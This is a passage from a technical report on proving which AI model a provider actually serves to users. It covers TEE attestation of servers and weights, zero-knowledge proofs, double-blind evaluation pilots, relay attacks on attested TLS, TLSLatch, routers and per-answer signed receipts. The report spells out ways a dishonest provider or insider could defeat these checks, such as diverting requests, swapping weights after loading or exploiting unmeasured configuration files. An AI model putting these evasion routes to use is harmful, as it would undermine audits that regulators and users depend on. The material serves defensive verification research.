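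A transparency log can support any of the three. Without one, a provider could show researchers one program and run another for selected customers. If users' software refuses any machine whose measurement is not in the log, the provider has to disclose every version it uses. Imamura describes a proposal by Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues for a service that records signed claims about source code, builds and reviews, and returns a receipt for each. Such a log shows who made each claim, but the claims in it can be false.

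No inspection can cover the lowest layers of software, such as the processor's microcode, because chipmakers keep them closed. *Double Blind Evals* argues that this is tolerable because every customer gets the same microcode, so a host can't alter it to target one victim. Libraries that a program loads while running can change without affecting the program's own hash, so the machine's attestation has to cover them separately.

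For AI services, the most practical arrangement is probably an open, reproducible server with secret weights, as in Imamura's example. Developers may resist this because they regard their serving code as a trade secret too.

### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs, and it doesn't depend on a trusted chip. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs for evaluation results. Their software converts a model into arithmetic constraints and, for each test question, produces a short proof that a model with a given weight hash gave a particular answer. The developer publishes the proofs with the score. A user can later challenge the provider to prove that a specific answer came from weights with the same hash.

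Producing a proof takes far longer than checking one. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to produce and needed a 219 GB key, while checking it took under 3 seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it generates. Llama-3.1-8B has 32,000 times as many parameters, and the resources needed for a proof grow roughly in proportion to the number of operations. These figures are from 2024, and newer systems may be much faster, but Imamura still considers general-purpose proofs impractical for audits that need a GPU. TEEs are therefore the more realistic option for large models at present.

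### What the pilots have tested

Developers and government institutes have begun to try evaluations inside TEEs, mainly to keep each side's secrets from the other. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial ran on an NVIDIA H100 with TEE support on Microsoft's cloud. In place of real secrets, Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute provided five rows of a public biology dataset.

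Both organisations reviewed and approved all the code before it ran. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing the evaluation and agreeing to it. The trial was useful practice, but the model and dataset were too small to show how the method would perform at scale. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026) acknowledges that the trial missed the central goal of having two organisations protect assets that were actually confidential.

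Google DeepMind and its partners reached that goal in 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model with secret weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the result that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with reserve prompts, which no model had processed before, from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content. Neither test let the evaluators see the weights or Google see the prompts.

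The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. OpenMined's software lets a party hide parts of its code as long as those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Gemini's serving code depended on Google's own private functions, and the team judged that replacing them would take too much engineering, so the evaluators couldn't inspect or automatically check all the code. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

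*Double Blind Evals* argues that, in general, the cloud provider and the chipmaker would have to collude to break a TEE's protection. In this pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the attestation report. The paper acknowledges that using Google's services for attestation increases the trust placed in Google. This arrangement may be good enough for an evaluator worried mainly about accidental leaks of its prompts. A regulator that suspects the developer of cheating would need an independent verifier and a full view of the code.

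Neither pilot tried to link the evaluation to the model the public uses. In the Gemini test, Google streamed the weights into the TEE during startup, and *Double Blind Evals* doesn't describe publishing a hash of them. A Gemini customer therefore has nothing to compare with the model that answers her questions. Adding a hash should be fairly easy, because the TEE already has the weights in memory and could sign their hash together with the score, as Schnabl and colleagues propose.

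## Attesting the serving machine and the weights it loads

An audit certificate is useful to a user only if the machine that answers her can show that it loaded weights with the certified hash. Attestation verifies the software on that machine fairly well, but the weights are harder to verify because the machine reads them from disk after the hardware has taken its main measurements.

### What the hardware records during start-up

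Most designs run the model in a confidential virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology, with NVIDIA GPUs attached. The server starts in stages:

1. The host's hypervisor places virtual firmware, the first program to run, in protected memory, and the processor hashes it.
2. The firmware reads its configuration, including ACPI tables, in which the hypervisor describes the virtual machine's hardware.
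3. The firmware loads the Linux kernel, sometimes through a boot loader. With the kernel come the initrd (a small temporary disk with the first programs to run) and the kernel command line (a line of start-up settings).
4. The kernel starts a container, a package that holds the inference engine and its libraries.
5. Software in the virtual machine checks the GPU, and the inference engine loads the weights onto it.

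Intel TDX fills one register, MRTD, when it creates the virtual machine. Four more, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start at zero, and software can extend them by the chaining rule described earlier. AMD SEV-SNP has a single launch measurement, which is complete before the virtual machine runs anything. The RTMR entries in the Intel column below follow Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*.

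| Component | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | MRTD | Launch measurement |
| Firmware configuration and ACPI tables | RTMR0 | No register, so measured code has to check them |
| Boot loader | RTMR1 | Not needed if the firmware loads the kernel directly |
| Kernel and command line | RTMR2 | Launch measurement, through a table of hashes |
| Container and inference engine | RTMR3, or a policy hash in MRCONFIGID | Policy hash in HOST_DATA |
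| GPU | The GPU's own report | The GPU's own report |

Other providers use the registers differently. enclaive's *Attestation Report* describes a layout with the kernel, boot settings and initrd in RTMR1, so a verifier has to know which layout a machine follows. AMD hardware also hashes the starting state of each virtual processor, so the same software has a different measurement on 32 virtual processors than on 64. The list of reference values needs an entry for each processor count.

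The table of hashes on AMD closes a gap described in *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement* (Murik and Franke, 2021). The hardware measured the firmware but not the kernel, so a host could supply a malicious kernel and still produce the expected measurement. Their remedy places hashes of the kernel, initrd and command line in memory next to the firmware before the hardware measures both, so changing the hashes or the firmware changes the measurement. If the host changes only the files, they no longer match the hashes and the firmware won't start the machine.

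Not every cloud offers this. On Google Cloud's AMD machines, the launch measurement covers the firmware and the processors' state but not the kernel. A virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip, records the later boot stages, and Google Cloud notes that software rather than hardware attests to those records. They are therefore weaker evidence for a verifier that distrusts the cloud company.

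Murik and Franke's method is also used for containers. The host writes the hash of a policy listing the permitted container images into a fixed field of the report. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes this for HOST_DATA, and the Linux kernel documentation describes MRCONFIGID as unchangeable storage for an identifier of the machine's configuration. The untrusted host can safely fill in the field because measured software inside the virtual machine compares the hash with the policy it received, and the verifier compares it with the policy it expects.

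Programs can still load other files after start-up. Imamura describes a Linux feature, the Integrity Measurement Architecture, that logs the hash of each file the system opens and extends a register with every entry. The log includes libraries loaded after start-up, but a verifier then has to evaluate many entries instead of comparing a few values.

### Joining the GPU's report to the processor's

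The GPU signs its own report with a key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company's attestation service checks this report and the processor's measurements against known good values.

Genuine reports from the processor and the GPU don't prove that the GPU is attached to that virtual machine. The encrypted session between the GPU and the virtual machine has to link them. The measured software should check the report of the GPU at the other end of its session and refuse to serve if the check fails. A verifier that knows this software can then infer from the processor's report that a genuine GPU is doing the work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a set-up in which the GPU also withholds its session keys until attestation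 succeeds.

Some AI chips have no TEE support. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, considers attaching such a chip to a TEE on the CPU. It warns that this isn't fully secure, because data travels to the chip unencrypted.

Even a chip with full support reports on its own hardware and firmware, not on the weights in its memory.

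### Four ways to bind the weights

When a server loads weights after start-up from a disk the host controls, its start-up measurement can be the same whether or not they are the inspected weights. Engineers have four main ways to make attestation cover the weights too.

| Method | What the signed report contains | When software checks the weights | What a change of model requires |
|---|---|---|---|
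| Weights inside the image | A hash covering the software and weights together | At start-up or on each read | A new image and reference value |
| Merkle root on the kernel command line | A measurement that includes the root | On each read from disk | A new root and reference value, but the same image |
| Server hashes the weights | The server's measurement and a separate digest of the weights | Once, during loading | A new digest |
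| Keys released after attestation | The loader's measurement | Only through decryption | Nothing that a user can see |

If the weights are inside the image, measured software still has to check them, because the hardware hashes only what is in memory at launch and hundreds of gigabytes of weights stay on disk. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) check the operating system's disk this way, using a program in the initrd that verifies the disk and encrypts it against later interference. Weights on the same disk would get the same protection. However, every software patch would then require rebuilding and approving an image that contains the whole model. Tinfoil chose the Merkle root instead so that it could use one software image for many models.

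With the third method, the server computes the digest of the weights and adds it to the report, as in Imamura's design for a secret model. One approved server can then run any model, and the report identifies which one. But the server has to hash the same bytes that it sends to the GPU. If it hashes the file and then reads it from disk a second time, the host can swap the contents in between. The verifier also has to trust every program in the virtual machine that can write to the report, because any of them could insert a false digest. RTMR3 seems a better place for the digest than a field that software can rewrite for each report, because nobody can remove an entry from RTMR3. If the server recorded every load there, loading a second model would leave a trace.

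The fourth method keeps the weights encrypted and gives the key only to a machine with an approved measurement. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the TEE runs a generic loader that contains no secrets, so every party can examine its code. To start a model, the loader sends its attestation report to a key service. The service checks the report and returns the key for the weights, encrypted so that only that TEE can decrypt it.

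The key service can run in the cloud company's own system, on the developer's machines or inside the TEE. The first option is the most convenient, but anyone who gains the right to edit its access policy can grant themselves the key. The service also has to stop releasing the key to retired versions of the loader. Otherwise an attacker could start one with a known flaw and use it to extract the weights.

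Key release protects the developer from theft but does little for someone who wants to know which model is running. It keeps the inspected weights from running on unapproved software, but approved software can still run other weights, because the generic loader has the same measurement whatever it loads. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise says that its version gives no protection against a malicious image supplied by the model provider. Key release could prove more if the inspector held the keys and the loader rejected any weights the inspector hadn't encrypted. A developer with secret weights will probably want key release anyway, and can combine it with a Merkle root or a digest in the attestation report.

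### How Modelwrap checks each read

Tinfoil's Modelwrap is a working example of the second method. Once its software has built the read-only disk image and computed the Merkle root, the process runs as follows:

1. Tinfoil puts the root on the kernel command line of the virtual machine.
2. The machine starts, and the measurement covers the command line along with the kernel.
3. The user's software compares the measurement with the expected value, which depends on the root.
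4. When the inference engine reads the weights, the kernel's dm-verity feature checks each block against the root. If a block doesn't match, the engine gets an error instead of the data.

The report therefore commits the machine to a particular set of weights before the machine reads any of them. The kernel checks the weights as it reads them, so the host cannot swap the file between checking and loading, and the engine needs no changes. Android phones have used the same mechanism to protect their system software since 2013.

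Tinfoil's own measurements suggest that verification slows deployment only modestly. Tinfoil builds the image once per model version, which took 13 minutes and 25 seconds for the 554 GB Kimi K2. Loading from a fast solid-state disk took about 80% longer with verification. Tinfoil expects to reduce this delay with a newer Linux kernel that reads verified disks roughly 35% faster. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity has nothing left to check, so it doesn't slow down responses to requests.

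### What can change after loading

For the same reason, dm-verity does not protect the weights once they have been read from disk. The attestation report remains valid even if the measured software then alters them in memory. Some inference engines can quantise weights as they load them, so a machine could read the inspected 16-bit file, pass every check and serve an 8-bit model. Some can also add an adapter or replace the weights while running, which is useful during training but dangerous here.

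A host can't do any of this to a protected machine unless the software inside gives it a way. The inspector, or whoever reviews the serving code, should therefore make sure that it excludes:

- commands that replace or edit weights after start-up;
- adapters from outside the committed image;
- quantisation during loading, unless the inspector tested the model in that form;
- a second set of weights, or a way to pass requests to another model;
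- remote log-in and plug-ins.

The verifier should also reject any machine that started in debug mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could monitor the software running in such a machine.

An attacker who exploits a bug in the inference engine could run their own code inside the TEE and change the weights without changing the launch measurement. Rehashing the weights periodically might not reveal the change, because an attacker who controlled the server could fake the result. A small server with few features is therefore easier to trust than a general-purpose engine, although most providers use general-purpose engines because they are fast.

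### An audit that found valid reports with altered behaviour

Reviewing code is not enough if the code reads unmeasured inputs, as an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service showed. The service runs features such as message summaries on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs with TEE support, so that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, can't read the messages. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the service before launch and reports in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* that it found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

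In one case, the system read a configuration file after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used a setting in that file to make the service load code that copied users' messages, and the attestation report would still have matched the reference value. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain and rejects ones known to be dangerous.

Another fault was that the measurement did not cover the ACPI tables. A malicious hypervisor could have used them to describe a fake device and give it access to protected memory. Meta added a boot loader that verifies the tables. On Intel TDX, the RTMR0 register would record a change to the tables, but only a verifier that checks RTMR0 would detect it.

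The auditors also found mistakes in how users' apps checked the reports. The apps trusted the security patch level that the firmware reported, so a compromised older version could have appeared up to date. The reports contained no nonce, so someone who broke into one machine could have replayed its report indefinitely. Meta now takes the patch level from a certificate signed by AMD and ties each report to a particular connection.

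Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the issues and partly resolved four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and gave its reasons for each. Trail of Bits concluded that the faults lay in the implementation rather than the idea of a TEE, but it expects other services to repeat them.

The audit was about privacy, and a service that has to prove which model it runs may need a stricter fix for the configuration file. Filtering out dangerous settings stops an insider from loading code, but a harmless-looking setting could still point the engine to different weights or turn on an adapter. Including the whole configuration in the measurement is safer.

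### What it costs to run

Attestation adds little overhead because it typically happens once, at start-up. Most of the runtime overhead comes from encrypting traffic between the CPU and the GPUs.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on a single H100 GPU running Llama-3-8B with the inference engine vLLM. Throughput fell by 15.4% with one request at a time and by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, with 64 requests at once. The first token of an answer took 9% longer to arrive with one request and 16% longer with 64.

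Tests on newer chips and several GPUs appeared in 2026, nearly all from companies that work in confidential computing. They include NVIDIA's figures, Asad and Grunseid's figures, Tinfoil's *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026). All the 2026 results below are for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation (the B200, B300 and RTX Pro 6000).

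| Source | Model and hardware | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one H100 | vLLM | 2.9% to 15.4% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, B300 system | SGLang, adapted | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), eight B200s | SGLang, adapted | About 3% at typical lengths |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one B200 | SGLang, standard | 34% to 39% |
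| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6, eight B300s | vLLM, standard | 30% to 57% |
| Yin and Wang | Models on RTX Pro 6000 and B300 | Not compared here | 13% to 27% |

The results differ mainly because of software. A processor controls a GPU by sending it commands, and Asad and Grunseid found that encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each. In one of their tests with standard vLLM, producing one more token for each of eight requests took about 185 commands. At 12 microseconds each, encryption would add about 2.2 milliseconds, close to the measured increase from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Throughput fell by a third, although the GPU's calculations were hardly any slower.

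An engine can avoid most of this by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single instruction. In confidential mode, standard engines also tend to stall after every token, because copying the token back to the processor blocks the program that schedules the next step. The adapted versions move that copy to a separate worker. With these changes, Asad and Grunseid cut the loss on a single GPU to under 1% in most tests.

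Software can't remove the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, this overhead was small for long answers but reached 14% for answers of 256 tokens. Techniques that providers use to save time also affect the overhead. In Verma and Drean's tests on one Blackwell GPU, speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, raised it from about 21–26% to about 70%.

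A provider that has adapted its software to confidential mode should probably expect to lose 1% to 8% of its throughput under ordinary load. That loss seems reasonable for a model that needs public approval. A provider that switches on confidential mode without adapting its software could lose a third or more, and might wrongly conclude that attestation slows serving too much to be practical.

### Can frontier-size models run this way?

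Remote attestation can cover a model that runs on several GPUs if the model fits in one machine with eight. The single-chip limit that Scher and Thiergart recorded in 2024 no longer applies, because NVIDIA has since released an eight-GPU mode for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and its Blackwell systems also support eight. Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs, which Hopper does not, so it protects better against a host that can tap the wiring.

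Eight B200s have about 1,460 GB of usable memory. At 8 bits per weight, that is enough for a model of roughly 1.4 trillion parameters, though users' conversations also need some of the memory. At 4 bits, the limit is nearly twice as high. Kimi K2.6 belongs to a family of models with about a trillion parameters, so Tinfoil's tests already cover a model of roughly frontier size. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, and some of those models may need more than one machine.

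Running one model across several machines is harder. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks the fast direct route between GPUs in different machines, so data has to pass through both machines' processors and their slower encrypted channels. This also complicates a common arrangement in which some machines read prompts and others write the answers. They did not measure the slowdown. A verifier would also need a valid report from every machine involved.

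New hardware may solve this. The TDISP standard would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly with a confidential virtual machine, but the systems in these tests did not yet support it. In NVIDIA's Rubin generation, the fast links between GPUs extend across a whole rack, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a version of its technology for frontier developers. NVIDIA also publishes a reference design for running secret models on customers' own machines. Buyers mostly want this hardware to keep weights and data secret, but it could also attest which weights a machine has loaded.

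## Proving that a user's request reached the attested machine

A provider can keep one machine that passes every check described so far and send its customers' questions to a different one. The approved machine's report is genuine, and anyone can request a copy, so a user who receives it learns only that such a machine exists. She also needs evidence that ties the report to her connection or to the answer she got.

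TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, lets the user's software confirm that it has reached the holder of a certificate for a particular web address. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* that this establishes a network identity but gives no assurance about the software behind it.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit the gap to read private requests. The user's software accepts a machine that the attacker can read. That machine forwards each request to the genuine service and returns the genuine answer, so the user notices nothing. A provider that wants to save money can use the same gap to answer requests with a cheaper model instead of forwarding them.

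### What the user's software has to check

Before sending a prompt, the software should run the usual attestation checks on the nonce, the signature, the firmware version, the measurement and the weights' hash. It should also check that the report contains a value unique to this connection, and withhold the prompt if any check fails.

The nonce and the measurement don't expose a diversion by themselves, because the provider can get a fresh report from the approved machine and hand it to the user. Only the link to the connection can do that. The user doesn't need to know which particular machine she reached, since any machine with an approved measurement runs the approved model. (A treaty inspector may also want proof that the machine sits in a given data centre, which is a harder problem.)

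The options for linking a user's request to the attested machine depend on how TLS creates its keys. The user's software picks a secret number x and sends X = g^x, where g is a public value. The server picks a secret y and sends Y = g^y. Both sides can compute g^xy, but an eavesdropper who sees only X and Y cannot. They use this shared secret to derive one set of keys for the rest of the handshake (the opening exchange of a connection) and another for the data that follows. The server also signs the handshake to show that it holds the private key for its certificate.

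An attestation report has a spare field that the measured software can fill. Designs differ in what they put there.

### Seven links that don't prevent relaying

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol, to test seven designs that deliver the report during the handshake. None prevented a relay attack, in which the user's software accepts a report from one machine while its connection ends at another.

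| Value in the report | Where it appears | Strongest link to the connection |
|---|---|---|
| The random number that the user's software sends in every TLS handshake (the TLS nonce) | Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp | None |
| A separate attestation nonce | No system listed | None |
| The server's public key | No system listed | None |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast (Edgeless Systems), Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | None |
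| Early exporter (a value derived early in the handshake), alone or with an attestation nonce | No system listed | Shared secret |
| Early exporter, attestation nonce and server's public key | A draft standard, since withdrawn | Shared secret |
| Sardar and colleagues' own proposal | Not yet in use | Handshake keys |

No mechanism in the table binds the attestation to the keys that encrypt the data, and Sardar and colleagues doubt that any method confined to the handshake can. These results are less negative than those Sardar (2026) reported in March in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, where none of the mechanisms bound the attestation even to the shared secret.

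The WhatsApp result is awkward because Meta had adopted the TLS nonce after the Trail of Bits audit to stop replay. Sardar argues that the TLS nonce doesn't prove freshness either. That criticism seems too strong for the simple case, since the user's software picks a new number for each connection and an old report would contain the wrong one. But preventing replay doesn't prevent relaying, because a new report can still come from the wrong machine. Sardar adds that the auditors, who used no formal methods, missed the relay attack.

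The secrets an attacker needs depend on the design. Slides by Sardar (2026) show that if the report contains only a nonce, the attacker needs no secret from the attested machine. According to Gu and colleagues' analysis, the attacker still needs credentials that the user's software will accept for the service. A dishonest provider already has these credentials, but an outsider would have to steal them.

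If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. MITRE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), the official record of the flaw in Cocos AI, lists physical access to the server and side-channel attacks among the ways to get it. The record gives the flaw a severity of 7.5 out of 10 but rates the attack as complex, and in March a US government agency added an assessment that noted no known exploitation. A provider may be able to get the key more easily, because it already has a copy if it creates the key elsewhere and loads it into the TEE. The measured software should therefore generate the key itself and have no way to export it.

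Most of the affected projects have accepted the finding. Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems published security advisories, and the consortium archived its prototype. In September, Privasys, another vendor, switched to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues' timeline shows no public response from Meta. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a reply from Anjuna, a company in the field, argues that the flaw lies in one protocol construction and does not affect the hardware or remote attestation itself. That seems right, because the same hardware can sign a report with a better value in the spare field.

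### Attesting after the handshake

One better option is to tie the attestation report to a value from the finished connection. *Application Layer Attestation* (2025), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft, proposes that the two sides complete the handshake first and then exchange attestation evidence tied to the resulting channel. A relay has separate connections to the user and the genuine machine, with different keys, so a report for one shouldn't be accepted on the other.

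Sardar and colleagues believe that this method can reach the data keys, but Usama and Tiru (2026), who presented the draft to the IETF, were still refining the formal analysis in March. Sardar also co-wrote the draft and so has a stake in the comparison. The vendors' advisories are good evidence for the finding against the older designs, but they don't show that the replacement is secure.

Another objection is that an ordinary app will start sending data once the handshake is over, which may be before the attestation result arrives. According to the record of a November 2025 meeting in the IETF's *SEAT* archive, Paul Wouters asked how to prevent this.

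### TLSLatch: holding the data until the check passes

Gu and colleagues' system, TLSLatch, puts a gate on the user's computer, outside the app and its TLS software. It works as follows:

1. The user's software opens a TLS connection. The gate lets the first message through and holds everything after it.
2. The server replies with Y. A program inside the confidential virtual machine confirms that a live local connection sent this Y, and obtains a hardware report containing b = H(server role, group, Y), where the group is the mathematical setting of the key exchange.
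3. The user's computer calculates b from the Y it received and compares it with the report.
4. If the values match and the other checks pass, the gate releases the waiting data and steps aside.

A relay can copy Y, but without y it can't compute the shared secret or read the prompt. Stealing the certificate's private key doesn't help, because that key only signs handshakes. A stolen y would expose only one connection. The scheme relies on the virtual machine's kernel and TLS software to keep y secret, so the measurement has to cover both.

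Sardar and colleagues fault one of the IETF drafts because the value in its report doesn't derive directly from a shared secret, and neither does Y. Gu and colleagues' written proof looks sound under its assumptions, but Sardar's team didn't test TLSLatch, so a formal check would be worthwhile. The proof also requires a full handshake each time, which rules out TLS's shortcuts for returning visitors.

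A user waiting seconds for a chatbot's answer wouldn't notice the delay TLSLatch adds. On servers with Hygon processors, TLSLatch added between 2.9 and 5.8 milliseconds to a 1 KB request, depending on the user's operating system. The extra time stayed near 4 milliseconds when the researchers simulated network delays of up to 100 milliseconds.

Attesting every new connection can slow a busy server. Each connection needs its own hardware report, which takes about 3.4 milliseconds to produce, and the test server levelled off at 270 to 290 requests per second. A batch mode, which confirms many connections with one report, reached 2,894 requests per second, or 94% of the speed of plain TLS. But batch mode doesn't hold data back until the check passes, and confirmation came 4.4 to 4.7 seconds after the oldest connection in a batch, which is too late to protect a private prompt. It may be enough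 for a user who only wants to know which model answered, since she can discard the answer if the check fails, though the batch report is weaker evidence about where the connection ended.

The IETF had not chosen a method by September 2026. According to the page for its *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport* working group, the group had adopted only a document on goals and use cases. The rival protocols, one with attestation during the handshake and the other after it, were still individual proposals. Until there is a standard, providers that want to connect users to attested machines have to choose a design themselves.

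### Where the router sits

All of this assumes that the user's connection ends at the machine that runs the model. In large services, the connection often ends earlier, at a gateway or router.

Some of these only spread the load, forwarding encrypted traffic without opening it, and TLSLatch works through them unchanged. Gu and colleagues also describe gateways that end the outer TLS connection but carry an inner message that only the attested machine can decrypt. Alibaba's confidential AI service works this way. Its software encrypts prompts with a key that it sets up once and reuses, which made short requests faster than with TLSLatch.

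A router that chooses a model based on a message's content has to read the message. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to decide whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. Inspecting only the reasoning model would have provided little evidence about the fast model's answers. A user of such a service would need evidence about both the router and the models behind it.

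| Arrangement | What the user can conclude from a valid report |
|---|---|
| A load balancer forwards encrypted traffic to an attested machine | Her prompt reached a machine with the approved model |
| A gateway opens the outer connection, and an inner encrypted message continues to the attested machine | The same, although the gateway sees when and how often she writes |
| An ordinary router reads the prompt, then picks a machine | She reached the provider, and an approved machine exists somewhere |
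| A router inside a TEE reads the prompt and passes it only to attested machines | One of the models on the router's approved list received her prompt |

To give the assurance in the last row, the router's code must check each model machine's report, compare the weights' hash with a list of approved hashes, and refuse to send the prompt to any machine that fails either check. The user's software then has to check only the router, whose measurement covers both the code and the list. The checks between machines add little time. Gu and colleagues found that a 1 KB exchange between two confidential virtual machines took 8.9 milliseconds when both attested to each other, compared with 6.1 when only the server attested.

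The inspector would have to approve the router as well as every model on the list. Even if each model passed inspection, a router that sends difficult or sensitive questions to the weakest model changes what users receive. For some services, it would be simpler to let users choose a model and connect directly to it.

A reseller, which buys access from the developer and sells it on, creates the same problem as an ordinary router. The developer's attested machine has a connection to the reseller, and the user has a separate one. The reseller can obtain a valid report for its own connection and still answer some customers with a cheaper model. Statistical tests have caught resellers apparently doing this, but proof requires evidence that passes through the reseller intact. Either the reseller must forward encrypted messages that it can't open, or each answer must carry its own evidence.

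### A signed receipt for each answer

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes receipts of this kind. The TEE signs three statements, here with σ for a signature and H for the hash function:

σ_model = Sign(H(weights), nonce)

σ_input = Sign(H(input), nonce)

σ_answer = Sign(H(system prompt, σ_input, σ_model, answer), nonce)

The last statement contains the other two, so it ties one answer to one input, one system prompt and one set of weights. To check it, the user's software hashes the prompt it sent and the answer it received, and compares the weights' hash with the approved one. If the provider keeps its system prompt secret, it has to publish a commitment to that prompt for the verifier to compare.

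Signing all this for every answer would be slow, so some of the work is done once and reused. The weights are hashed at start-up, because hashing took 58 to 65 seconds for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hardware reports are also slow, so the TEE creates a signing key in its protected memory, has the hardware attest to that key once, and then uses it to sign the receipts. In tests where several parties asked questions about a private document, hardware attestation added 0.07% to 0.13% to the computing time, and using the signing key cut this to between 0.003% and 0.005%.

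The paper's other saving is to batch receipts in a Merkle tree. With four users, A to D, the TEE hashes each user's request and answer into a leaf (L_A to L_D) and gets one hardware signature on the root:

root = H(H(L_A, L_B), H(L_C, L_D))

User C receives L_C, L_D and H(L_A, L_B), which is enough to recompute the root and check the signature. Salting the leaves keeps C from guessing what D asked. The work per user falls as the batch grows, and the proofs stay short. In a batch of 4,096 answers, each user would need only 12 extra hashes, or 384 bytes with SHA-256. A chat service should also put the model's hash and the user's nonce in each leaf, so that every receipt can be checked on its own.

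Receipts make it harder to swap models through a relay attack. A relay or reseller can read the conversation, but if it changes the prompt or substitutes another model's answer, the hashes no longer match. For a user who cares only about which model answered, a receipt may be more useful than a secure link to the machine, and it also works through an untrusted router. A user who cares about privacy needs the secure link as well.

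A provider could still ask the attested model the same question several times and deliver the answer it likes best, with a valid receipt. The measured software can make this harder by refusing to answer twice for the same nonce, though a provider with many machines could send the question to each one. Receipts also arrive late, because chat services usually display an answer as the model writes it, and the TEE can't sign the whole answer until the end. The app should treat a missing receipt as a failure, since otherwise a dishonest reseller will leave it out.

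### Who checks on behalf of ordinary users

Few people will compare hashes themselves, so software or an institution has to do it for them. The provider's app can check every connection automatically, but the provider also writes the app, so a green tick proves nothing unless outsiders can examine the app and confirm that everyone gets the same version. A website is less suitable for the check because the provider sends the page's code again on each visit and could give one visitor a version that accepts anything.

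A separate program from an independent organisation would avoid this conflict of interest. TLSLatch shows that this is feasible, since its gate runs on Windows, macOS and Linux without any change to the app. But the user would have to install the program, and the provider would have to end TLS connections inside the attested machine. It would be easier for the app to send receipts to an outside verifier, such as a regulator, which can check the signatures and the weights' hash without seeing the conversation. The user's device would still have to confirm that the receipts' hashes match her own prompt and answer.

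An inspector can also pose as a user by opening ordinary accounts, asking ordinary questions and checking the evidence that comes back. If a provider diverted 1% of requests at random, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one diverted request (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But if the provider diverted only requests from a particular country or group of customers, checks from accounts outside that group could miss the diversion, however many were made.

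An inspector's requests also have to look like any other user's. If only inspectors ask for attestation reports, the provider can recognise them and send their requests to the approved machine. Every copy of the app should therefore ask for a report and a receipt by default, even if most copies never examine them closely. The provider then can't tell which users are checking, and a fairly small number of careful users can protect many of the rest.

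## System prompts, sampling settings and tools that change behaviour while the weights stay the same

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. A hash of the base weights alone might therefore be the same for both, in which case a user with a valid attestation report for those weights couldn't tell which product she was using.

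Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. It reported that Fable's safeguards kept it from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, and that Mythos had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. An inspector who tested Fable 5 and certified its weights as useless to hackers would have certified Mythos 5 as well.

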